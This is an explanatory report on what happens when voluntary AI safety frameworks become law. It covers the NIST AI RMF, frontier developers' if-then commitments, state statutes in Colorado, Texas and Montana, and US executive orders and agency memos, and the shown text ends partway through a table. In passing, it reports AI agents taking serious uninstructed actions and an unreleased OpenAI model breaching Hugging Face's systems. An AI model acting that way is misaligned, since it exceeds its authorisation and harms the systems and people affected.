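# What Happens to AI Safety Frameworks When Voluntary Guidance Becomes Law

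## What are voluntary AI safety frameworks, and how can they become law?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a published set of practices for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. No law requires anyone to follow it. Government agencies write some of these frameworks, and the companies that build the most capable AI models write others. In the past few years, lawmakers have begun to give them legal effect, a process called codification. A legislature can copy a framework into a statute, refer to it in one, reward companies that use it, or require companies to follow the frameworks they wrote for themselves.

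People disagree about what happens to a framework when it becomes law. It might become stricter, since companies can now be penalized for violating it. It might instead be weakened until every company it covers will accept it, or it might stop changing while AI models keep improving. The evidence is still early. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026, and that only a few jurisdictions had started to make parts of it a legal requirement.

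### The NIST framework and agency guidelines

The best-known government framework in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), usually shortened to the NIST AI RMF. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Congress asked for an AI framework in a 2020 statute, and NIST released this one after a public request for information, three workshops and two drafts.

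The core of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has four functions. "Govern" covers who in the organization answers for which decisions, what policies exist, and how much risk the leadership will accept. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, in enough detail to make an initial decision about whether to build it. "Measure" covers testing, both before release and regularly afterwards. "Manage" covers acting on the results, starting with the most important risks. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, which NIST phrases as outcomes. One subcategory of "Measure" is that testers have shown the system to be safe and its remaining risk is within the organization's risk tolerance. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions are not a checklist and that an organization may choose some categories and leave out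 others.

NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organization sets its own. Two companies could follow the entire framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model. This flexibility is reasonable in a document meant for organizations of any size in any sector, but it is awkward for a legislator who wants to require compliance, since it is hard to say what would count as non-compliance.

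NIST called its *AI Risk Management Framework* a "living document", gave it version numbers for major and minor changes, and promised a review with formal outside input by 2028. It has since added a companion document on generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note on critical infrastructure (April 2026). Version 1.0 of the framework is now under revision, according to its web page.

Agency guidelines are usually narrower. In October 2026, for example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take serious actions that nobody instructed them to take. (NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the federal cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the term that a White House order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of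 "artificial intelligence"; as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, the order left existing legal definitions alone for now.)

Some agency guidance has practical force even if no statute requires compliance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners to use when they evaluate how a bank uses AI (OCC, 2026). A bank that reads it learns what examiners will look for and has good reason to prepare accordingly.

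### Company frameworks and the if-then commitment

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes the frameworks as processes for deciding when a system has reached a high-risk capability threshold, which triggers a specific risk assessment and countermeasures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members maintain such frameworks, says developers already had broad risk policies, but conventional risk management may not be able to handle some extreme risks.

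Voluntary AI safety frameworks are built on if-then commitments. If a model turns out to be able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early piece of UK government guidance, recommended that companies specify risk thresholds in advance and commit to particular mitigations at each one.

OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks is an example of a complete commitment. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks a few areas of capability and sets measurable thresholds in each, at two levels. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open new pathways. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws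 and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, both during development and before deployment.

The condition was met on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. A weakness in the "then" half had been visible for more than a year. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. The word "sufficiently" also lets OpenAI judge whether the safeguards are enough, even though it wrote the threshold, ran the tests and picked the safeguards itself.

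Commitments of this type became something of an international norm in May 2024, when 16 AI companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they will do if a model reaches them. In the most demanding clause, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution works.

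The same text allows the companies' approaches to change. Because the science is still evolving, they "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies say so publicly and give reasons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that the company policies it compared also combine conditions for halting development with a right to update the policy as understanding improves. This flexibility makes sense for a young field, but it also means that a company can remove a commitment just when keeping it becomes expensive.

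A company that breaks a voluntary commitment gets some bad press but no legal penalty. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given the institute that access.

### Six routes into law

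The same sentence about testing a model can enter the law by several routes, which differ in who writes the content, who can change it afterwards, and the consequences of a breach. *Incentives or Obligations*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, reviews the American versions.

The most direct way for a legislature to make a voluntary framework binding is to name it in a statute. Colorado's original AI Act did this when it required companies that deploy AI systems to run a risk management program in line with the NIST AI RMF, the international standard ISO 42001 or a comparable framework. Lawyers call this use of an outside document "incorporation by reference". The standards body writes the content, and the statute sets the penalty for ignoring it. A static reference fixes one edition, and only the legislature can move the law to a newer one. A dynamic reference follows the current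 edition, so a standards body with no power to legislate changes companies' legal duties whenever it revises its text.

A safe harbor rewards a company that follows a recognized framework by giving it legal protection, commonly in one of two forms. An affirmative defense, which Texas offers, lets a company defeat a claim by proving that it followed the framework. With a rebuttable presumption, which a bill in Washington State would give to deployers, the court assumes that the company complied unless the other side shows otherwise. The standards body again writes and revises the content, though one New York bill that Fryc describes would let the state's attorney general designate additional standards. A company that doesn't follow the framework faces no penalty for that, but it lacks the safe harbor's protection if someone sues.

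An own-framework duty requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework whose content it chooses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose this duty. The company can revise its framework, but it faces civil penalties if it doesn't follow it. These statutes also contain terms that companies cannot change. A compute threshold, measured in the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training, determines which models the law covers. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", as defined in the statute. A law may also set a floor, a minimum level of safety practice that applies whatever the company's framework says; without one, the easiest way for a company to avoid a breach is to commit to less in its framework.

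In the European Union, the main instrument is a code of practice, a document that a regulator has experts draft with industry. It shows one accepted way to meet broader legal duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works under the EU's AI Act. A developer may use the code to demonstrate that it meets the Act's binding obligations, and a developer that declines to sign must demonstrate this by other means. The regulator can change the code through its own procedure, without a new statute. A company that leaves the code therefore loses an accepted way to prove compliance, but it can be fined only for breaking the Act itself.

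Executive orders and procurement rules do not go through the legislature. A president or an agency writes them, and a successor can revoke them with a signature. They bind government departments first and affect companies mostly as vendors, which lose the contract if they will not meet the terms.

Finally, guidance can acquire legal weight without a lawmaker's decision. In a negligence suit, the court must decide what reasonable care would have been, and published guidance is evidence of that. Fryc quotes a 2012 federal ruling that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible" on this point. The issuer determines what the guidance says, each court decides how much it counts, and a company that fell short may owe damages to the person it harmed. Following all of the guidance doesn't guarantee protection either. Fryc notes that courts weighing punitive damages have made exceptions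 for manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn about it.

Fryc concludes that frameworks like NIST's are already becoming "de facto legal requirements", which seems to go further than his evidence supports. The rulings he cites on how courts weigh industry standards involve a school district, a cruise line and makers of cars and tires. They make it likely that a court would treat the NIST AI RMF the same way, but because that framework lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, it will give a jury less specific guidance for judging conduct than a standard for fuel tanks.

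### Hardening, dilution, freezing

Hardening, the first of three possible outcomes, is a change that makes a framework's commitments more binding, more specific or more demanding. Law can cause it because penalties discourage companies from breaking their promises, and a rule that covers every competitor keeps careful companies from losing business. Evidence of hardening would be a company replacing "we will consider external testing" with a named test, a deadline and a consequence, or adding a safeguard it had never offered while the framework was voluntary.

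Dilution is the loss of demanding content when a framework is trimmed to suit everyone it will bind. It can happen in the legislature, which can be checked by comparing the voluntary text with the statute, including whether any law includes the Seoul clause about not developing a model at all. It can also happen in a company's legal department, which may advise against publishing any promise that a prosecutor could later quote. This can be checked by comparing the company's framework before and after the legal duty.

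Freezing means that revision slows or stops after codification, so the text falls behind the technology. Signs of it would be longer gaps between versions, statutes that cite superseded editions, and thresholds that stay in place long after models have passed them. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this worry an "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

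These outcomes can occur together, so "did the framework get stronger?" is a poor question. At least four measures can change independently. How binding a framework is depends on who can enforce it and the consequences of a breach. How demanding it is depends on what a company has to do or give up. How specific it is depends on how well an outsider could tell whether the company kept its commitments. The fourth measure is how quickly the text gets revised.

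If a law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, and that framework is vague, the framework becomes more binding when the law takes effect but no more demanding or specific. If the company then rewrites it with exact but easier thresholds, it becomes more specific and less demanding. An advocate and a critic of the law could both describe the rewritten framework accurately and reach opposite conclusions about it.

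*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The assessment found many commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had done it. If the typical framework starts this low, making it law has more room to strengthen it than to weaken it. The overall score combines how demanding a framework is with how specific it is, so scores on the separate criteria will be more useful than the total for tracking what a law changes.

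Speed of revision looks like the easiest measure because versions have dates, but it is also the easiest to misread. A revision can weaken a framework, and a law that prevents a company from quietly deleting a safeguard will appear in the data as slower revision. Anyone counting versions therefore has to record whether each one strengthened or weakened the framework.

### The missing comparison

If a company tightens its framework six months after a law takes effect, it is hard to tell whether it would have done so anyway. Frameworks change for many other reasons, and no one can observe the same company in the same year without the law.

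The date of a framework's revision is weak evidence of what caused it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rework its Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, so a before-and-after count would attribute the change to the law. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two different reasons: early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's account does not settle whether the law contributed, because companies have reasons to present a change as their own idea.

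In the opposite case, in April 2025, OpenAI moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of its framework and into its other policies. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 five months later. If the law had come first, the change would have looked like a clear example of a law weakening a framework.

Guidance can also change for political reasons. The "super intelligence" order changed the vocabulary of federal guidance within weeks, even though neither the risks nor the statutes had changed. Competition also matters, because a developer has a reason to drop a costly safeguard if a rival releases a similar model without it, whether or not the law requires the safeguard.

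Company practice can also shape the law. Zhang and colleagues find the EU code, the California and New York laws and the companies' own policies converging on the same basic structure, and the companies had it first. If a statute copies what leading developers already do, their compliance the next year will be excellent, but it won't be evidence of what the statute achieved. A company that expects a law to pass may also rewrite its framework while the bill is still in committee, so some of the law's effects may appear before it is passed.

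The usual remedy would be a control group of companies that the law doesn't cover. But there are few frontier developers, and those below a compute threshold differ from those above it in size, money and the danger of their models. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because a company that publishes one framework for all its markets applies changes made for a Californian statute in places where California has no jurisdiction.

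One partial substitute is to compare the clauses in a single framework that a law touches with those it leaves alone. Another is to compare the date of each revision with the bill's progress, and to read the public reasons that the Seoul signatories promised to give for their changes. Older fields such as workplace safety also have decades of history from before and after codification. Sometimes the record from before any law can rule out an explanation. In January 2023, before Colorado or any other state had written the AI RMF into a statute, NIST scheduled its formal review for as late as 2028. A long wait for version 2.0 would therefore not, on its own, be evidence that codification kept the framework from changing.

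## What happened when states wrote the NIST framework into law?

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to write the NIST AI RMF into a statute, and Texas and Montana followed in 2025. Two years after passing its law, and before any company had to comply with it, Colorado passed a replacement that does not mention NIST. The three states used the framework in quite different ways, so the exact wording of each law matters.

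### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers, the businesses that use "high-risk" AI systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk management program. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home.

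The act used NIST's framework as one way to judge that program. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the deployer's size, the kind of systems it used, the amount and sensitivity of its data, and the guidance in a risk framework. That framework could be "the latest version" of the AI RMF, ISO 42001, another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or one the attorney general designated.

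The statute required a deployer to have a reasonable program, and NIST's guidance was part of the test of what was reasonable. A company with a good reason to depart from a NIST recommendation could presumably still comply. Fryc describes a stricter duty, to run a program that "aligns with" one of the frameworks.

A program of this kind also helped a deployer earn a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which would apply if the attorney general sued. To earn it, the deployer had to meet all of its duties under the act's section on deployers, and the NIST-based program was one of several. The others included impact assessments, annual reviews and notices to consumers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

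The act's affirmative defense was stricter. A company had to discover and cure the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of the AI RMF *and* ISO 42001. The duty joined the same two documents with "or", so a company with only a NIST program could satisfy the duty and still fail this version of the defense. It could try to qualify under the alternative for "another" recognized framework, though "another" suggests a framework other than those two. The company had the burden of proof, and both the presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued.

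A draft of the Colorado act from early May 2024 would have let deployers rely on any recognized framework, however weak. Before the final votes on May 8, legislators added a requirement that alternative frameworks be at least as strict as the act. This small case of hardening closed a gap that would have let an industry group promote an easy framework of its own.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the program if they met certain other conditions. A bank counted as fully compliant with the statute if its regulator already examined it under published guidance on high-risk AI that had equivalent requirements.

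### Delay and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024. Legal Dive reported that he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry, would have preferred a national law, and asked legislators to revisit the compliance rules. In August 2025, legislators postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, without changing the act's substance (BABL AI, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, since updated). On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit against the act continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

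The legislature passed a replacement on May 9, 2026, and Polis signed it five days later. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worry about overregulation, which also motivated the Trump administration's attempts to preempt state AI laws and an EU agreement to delay parts of its AI Act. A bipartisan Colorado committee recommended the new approach. None of Goodwin's reasons concerns the quality of the NIST framework.

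Fryc had reported that the working group's proposal removed the references to outside standards. The enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also does not mention NIST, ISO 42001 or any other risk framework, and it gives no presumption or defense to a company that follows one. It states twice that compliance with the act is no defense under other laws.

*Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) lists the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programs among the provisions the legislature removed. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A deployer must tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and they can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person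 review the decision. The developer must give the deployer documentation about the system's uses and limits.

The new law is less demanding than the old one, but more specific. It is much easier to check whether a rejected applicant received an explanation within 30 days than it would have been to check whether a company's risk program was reasonable in light of NIST's guidance. The Colorado General Assembly doesn't seem to have expected the new law to require much enforcement work. It gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of an additional employee.

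The main provisions of the new law, including the repeal, take effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 duties formally apply from June 30, 2026 until the end of the year. But only the attorney general could enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser had confirmed he would not do so that summer. That period could be extended, because a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

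Colorado therefore provides little evidence of how companies behave when a state can penalize them for ignoring the NIST framework. Some companies may have built programs in preparation, but no court had to decide whether a program was good enough.

### Texas and Montana

Texas lawmakers also started with a broader bill. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* reports that the version introduced in December 2024 would have regulated high-risk AI systems extensively, but the legislature pared it back. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reports that Governor Greg Abbott signed the narrower bill on June 22, 2025. It took effect at the start of 2026.

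The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or TRAIGA, prohibits a short list of AI uses but does not require any company to run a risk program. Most of the prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A discriminatory effect is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent.

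NIST appears only in the defenses. A court cannot hold a company liable if the company discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review defense is the only one that also requires the company to "substantially" comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

The statute names NIST's July 2024 companion on generative AI, not the core AI RMF. A company can also use the defense without following any framework if it finds its violation by having testers attack the system. Fryc therefore overstates NIST's role by describing this as a defense for companies that comply with the AI RMF.

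TRAIGA also contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", even if the person follows no framework. The effect of this presumption is unclear, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is narrower still. It mostly limits government power by protecting the right to own and use computing resources. One section deals with critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*, the bill as introduced required operators to be able to shut the AI down and return to human control, and to review their risk policies every year. Legislators removed both requirements.

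The surviving duty, found in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is to write a risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and must consider guidance in "the latest version" of the AI RMF, an ISO standard or another recognized framework. This timing doesn't fit the framework very well, because NIST's "Map" function is supposed to inform the initial decision about whether to build a system, and a policy written after deployment comes too late for that.

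The Montana act has other drafting problems. It cites the international standard ISO 42001 as "ISO/IEC 4200", and the mistake went from the bill into the state's code. The section applies to AI systems that make "a consequential decision", a term the act never defines. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance, and the act does not require that plan to be about AI. There is no penalty for an operator that writes no policy.

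This is a fairly clear case of legislators diluting their own bill. They removed an engineering requirement that an inspector could have tested by asking the operator to turn the system off, and kept a duty to write a document that takes NIST's guidance into account.

### One company under three laws

Suppose a company with 300 employees uses a language model to rank job applicants. It runs a risk program based on the current AI RMF but has never adopted ISO 42001. An internal review finds that the model has been ranking applicants with disabilities too low. The company fixes the problem, but the state attorney general still opens a case.

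Colorado's 2024 act requires the program, so having one avoids a violation. If the company has also done its impact assessments, annual reviews and notices, the court will presume that it took reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. The company's affirmative defense is weaker. It found the discrimination in one of the approved ways and cured it, but it doesn't comply with ISO 42001, so it would have to persuade the court that its program qualifies in some other way. It must also report the discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of finding it.

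Under Colorado's 2026 law, the program has no legal value of its own. The company has to notify applicants and explain rejections. If it forgot to, the attorney general would normally have to give it 60 days to fix the violation, whether or not it had a program. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this right, which expires in 2030. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Existing anti-discrimination law covers the biased ranking itself. The program might still be useful, since the company must keep records for three years and a NIST-based program would produce some of them.

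In Texas the company probably hasn't violated TRAIGA, because it didn't intend to discriminate. If the attorney general alleges intent, the program could still defeat the whole claim, because the company found the problem through internal review and the AI RMF presumably counts as "another" recognized framework, even though the statute names the Generative AI Profile. This defense could save the company between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation that the court considers impossible to cure.

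The Texas defense is strange, however, because it is hard to imagine a company learning from an internal review that it had discriminated on purpose, unless one team had acted without the others' knowledge. A company also avoids a lawsuit without following any framework if it fixes a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice and documents what it did.

So the same program is required and moderately useful under the first law, irrelevant under the second, and optional but potentially decisive under the third. None of these laws would protect the company if a rejected applicant sued under another law.

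### Reasonable care without a statute

The framework can count as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence suit, even in a state whose laws don't mention it. Fryc quotes a South Carolina appeals court that in 2000 called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative".

Either side in a lawsuit can use the NIST framework. A plaintiff could show the jury that NIST recommends testing a system before release, and ask why the company didn't. A company that did test could point to the same passage to show that it acted as a careful business would.

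The framework probably offers a company less protection in a strict liability case, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective or came without an adequate warning. Fryc thinks AI systems will most likely fall under strict liability, though he acknowledges that this is not yet established. Plaintiffs are already pursuing strict liability in lawsuits over chatbots.

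He also writes that following NIST and ISO standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases", meaning that it could decide them. This seems too strong. By his own account, a minority of states do not consider industry standards in such cases. More importantly, strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, while the AI RMF covers how an organization manages risk. A company could carry out all four of the framework's functions conscientiously and still release a defective model.

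Companies also risk punitive damages. Courts have usually treated compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith, but Fryc lists exceptions, including a manufacturer that met the standards while resisting safer designs for economic reasons. A NIST program could make things worse for such a company, because "Map" and "Measure" produce written records of known risks. A plaintiff's lawyer could use a memo that identifies a danger and then accepts it as within the company's risk tolerance.

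Some legislators want to turn this kind of evidence into a safe harbor. Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect AI developers from product liability suits if they tested and audited their systems according to industry best practices and filed a data sheet with the attorney general. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

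### Proving compliance with a framework that has no pass marks

It is still unclear how a company would prove that it complies with the AI RMF. NIST never defined a minimum standard for compliance, because a flexible, voluntary guide doesn't need one.

State legislators mostly avoided the issue by choosing weak verbs. An infrastructure operator in Montana could read the framework, reject most of its recommendations, record its reasons, and still have a policy that "considers" NIST's guidance. Colorado's "reasonable considering" was not much stricter. Texas requires substantial compliance with the Generative AI Profile, which leaves open how much compliance is substantial. Colorado's affirmative defense had the hardest wording to apply, because it required a company to be "in compliance with" a document that does not define compliance.

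In practice, the company would have had to argue from its records of who was responsible for the ranking model, what they thought could go wrong, which tests they ran, and what they did about the results. But one outcome in "Measure" is that a system's remaining risk should be within the organization's tolerance. If the company had decided in advance to tolerate a high error rate for applicants with disabilities, and the model stayed below that rate, the company would have achieved the outcome. The attorney general could reply that the tolerance itself was unreasonable, and may well be right, but that is a question about Colorado's standard of reasonable care, which the NIST framework doesn't settle.

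Colorado's 2024 act let the attorney general make rules about the content of risk programs and the requirements for the defense, so the state could have set the thresholds for compliance that NIST left out. Companies would then have been following Colorado's rules, even though the act cited the NIST framework. The act's reference to ISO 42001 might also have helped, because outside auditors can certify a company against that standard.

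NIST's recent work on testing doesn't supply a common pass mark either. In August 2026 it published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft until October 6. The method should help a company explain to a court why it chose certain tests, but a regulator comparing two companies will still have to interpret two different sets of tests.

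### What the "latest version" refers to

The current revision of the AI RMF came from the White House, not the states. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice about the instruction and describes a revised version as "in progress". More than sixteen months after the instruction, version 1.0 is still current.

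Colorado's 2024 act, TRAIGA and the Montana law all use dynamic references, which include later versions of the framework. When NIST publishes its revision, Montana's infrastructure operators will therefore have to consider the new text.

Colorado's 2024 act was meant to prevent discrimination, yet it would have judged companies partly by a document from which the White House had ordered NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The effect on the framework's material on bias won't be clear until the new version appears. For the affirmative defense, the drafters required alternatives to the NIST framework to be at least as strict as the act. They put no such condition on the NIST framework itself, so a weaker edition would have qualified automatically.

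Texas is less exposed to this revision because its law, TRAIGA, refers to the Generative AI Profile, a separate document that NIST could leave unchanged when it revises the core framework.

Another problem with pointing to the latest version is that NIST has mostly updated its AI guidance by publishing companion documents. A preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which was open for comment until January 30, 2026, adds priorities for AI to the agency's existing Cybersecurity Framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a de facto benchmark.

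The concept note that NIST published in April 2026 is more relevant to Montana. It proposes an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, with guidance for energy, water and transportation operators. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the note is neither a finished profile nor a formal update to the framework. Even if NIST finishes the profile, a court might not consider it part of the framework's "latest version". Montana's operators would then have to consider a general text from 2023, and could ignore the guidance written for them. Texas avoided this uncertainty by naming a specific profile, but that profile was written for generative AI, while TRAIGA covers AI systems of every kind.

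The framework's name may also become an issue. NIST has started to use the White House's preferred term, "Super Intelligence (SI)", in new publications, including a November 2026 draft report on attacks against machine learning (NIST, 2026). The state laws identify the framework by a title that contains "artificial intelligence". If NIST renames it, a court would probably accept the renamed document as the latest version, but a company that preferred the old version could argue that it still applies.

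## What became of US agency guidance and executive orders on AI?

A president can make voluntary guidance binding without a new law by telling agencies to use powers Congress has already given them. The main federal rules on frontier AI came about this way in 2023, and the next president revoked them in 2025. Over roughly the same period, Congress wrote a lesser-known idea from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into law, and that law is still in force.

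### The 2023 commitments and Executive Order 14110

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to "red-team" their models before release, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make the models misbehave. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), share information about risks with governments and each other, and publish their models' capabilities and limitations. The other four commitments covered bug reporting, labels for AI-generated content, research on social risks, and work on problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September.

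The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made part of this mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and its red-team test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

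The order made the commitments on testing and security more binding but hardly any stricter. A company had to report its test results and what it had done about them, but it could still release a model that performed badly.

In January 2024 the White House announced that developers had begun to report. That September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as Lewis Brisbois notes. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take public comments first.

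Parts of Order 14110 survived elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, traces the high compute thresholds in state bills to the order. The government's AI Safety Institute also survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Voluntary testing therefore continued after the legally required reporting ended.

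### The June 2026 order

The administration reconsidered mandatory review in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, a limited release. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, saying that the White House was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

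The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. He had postponed it for two weeks over concerns about stifling innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* notes that an earlier version reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to a model before release, while the signed one allows up to 30 days and leaves the decision to the developer.

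Federal agencies must first develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. They also set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a particular model meets it, Pillsbury explains. The developer may then let the government examine the model before other trusted partners receive it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The order rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

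Order 14110 had a public threshold, so a company could work out whether the order applied to it. The new threshold is secret, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. But it measures the capability that the government is worried about, while the old threshold, the number of training operations, measured that capability only roughly. Participation is voluntary, but the new arrangement should be easier to keep current than the old one because officials can change the tests as models improve without a new order from the president.

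It is less clear how voluntary the June order is in practice. According to CSIS, on June 12, ten days after the signing, the government used its export control powers to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. That gives developers good reason to show officials their next models early, even if the June order lets them refuse.

### Rules for the government's own AI

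In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-24-10. The memo set minimum practices for agencies using AI that could affect people's safety or rights, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt these practices. After that, they had to stop using any system that didn't follow them unless they had an extension or a waiver.

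Three days into his second term, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3, 2025. It merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept more of the old practices than one might expect after a change of administration.

| Practice required by M-24-10 | What M-25-21 did with it |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | Kept |
| Testing before use | Kept |
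| Independent evaluation | Changed into a review within the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Kept |
| Regular risk reviews and fixes for new risks | Merged into monitoring |
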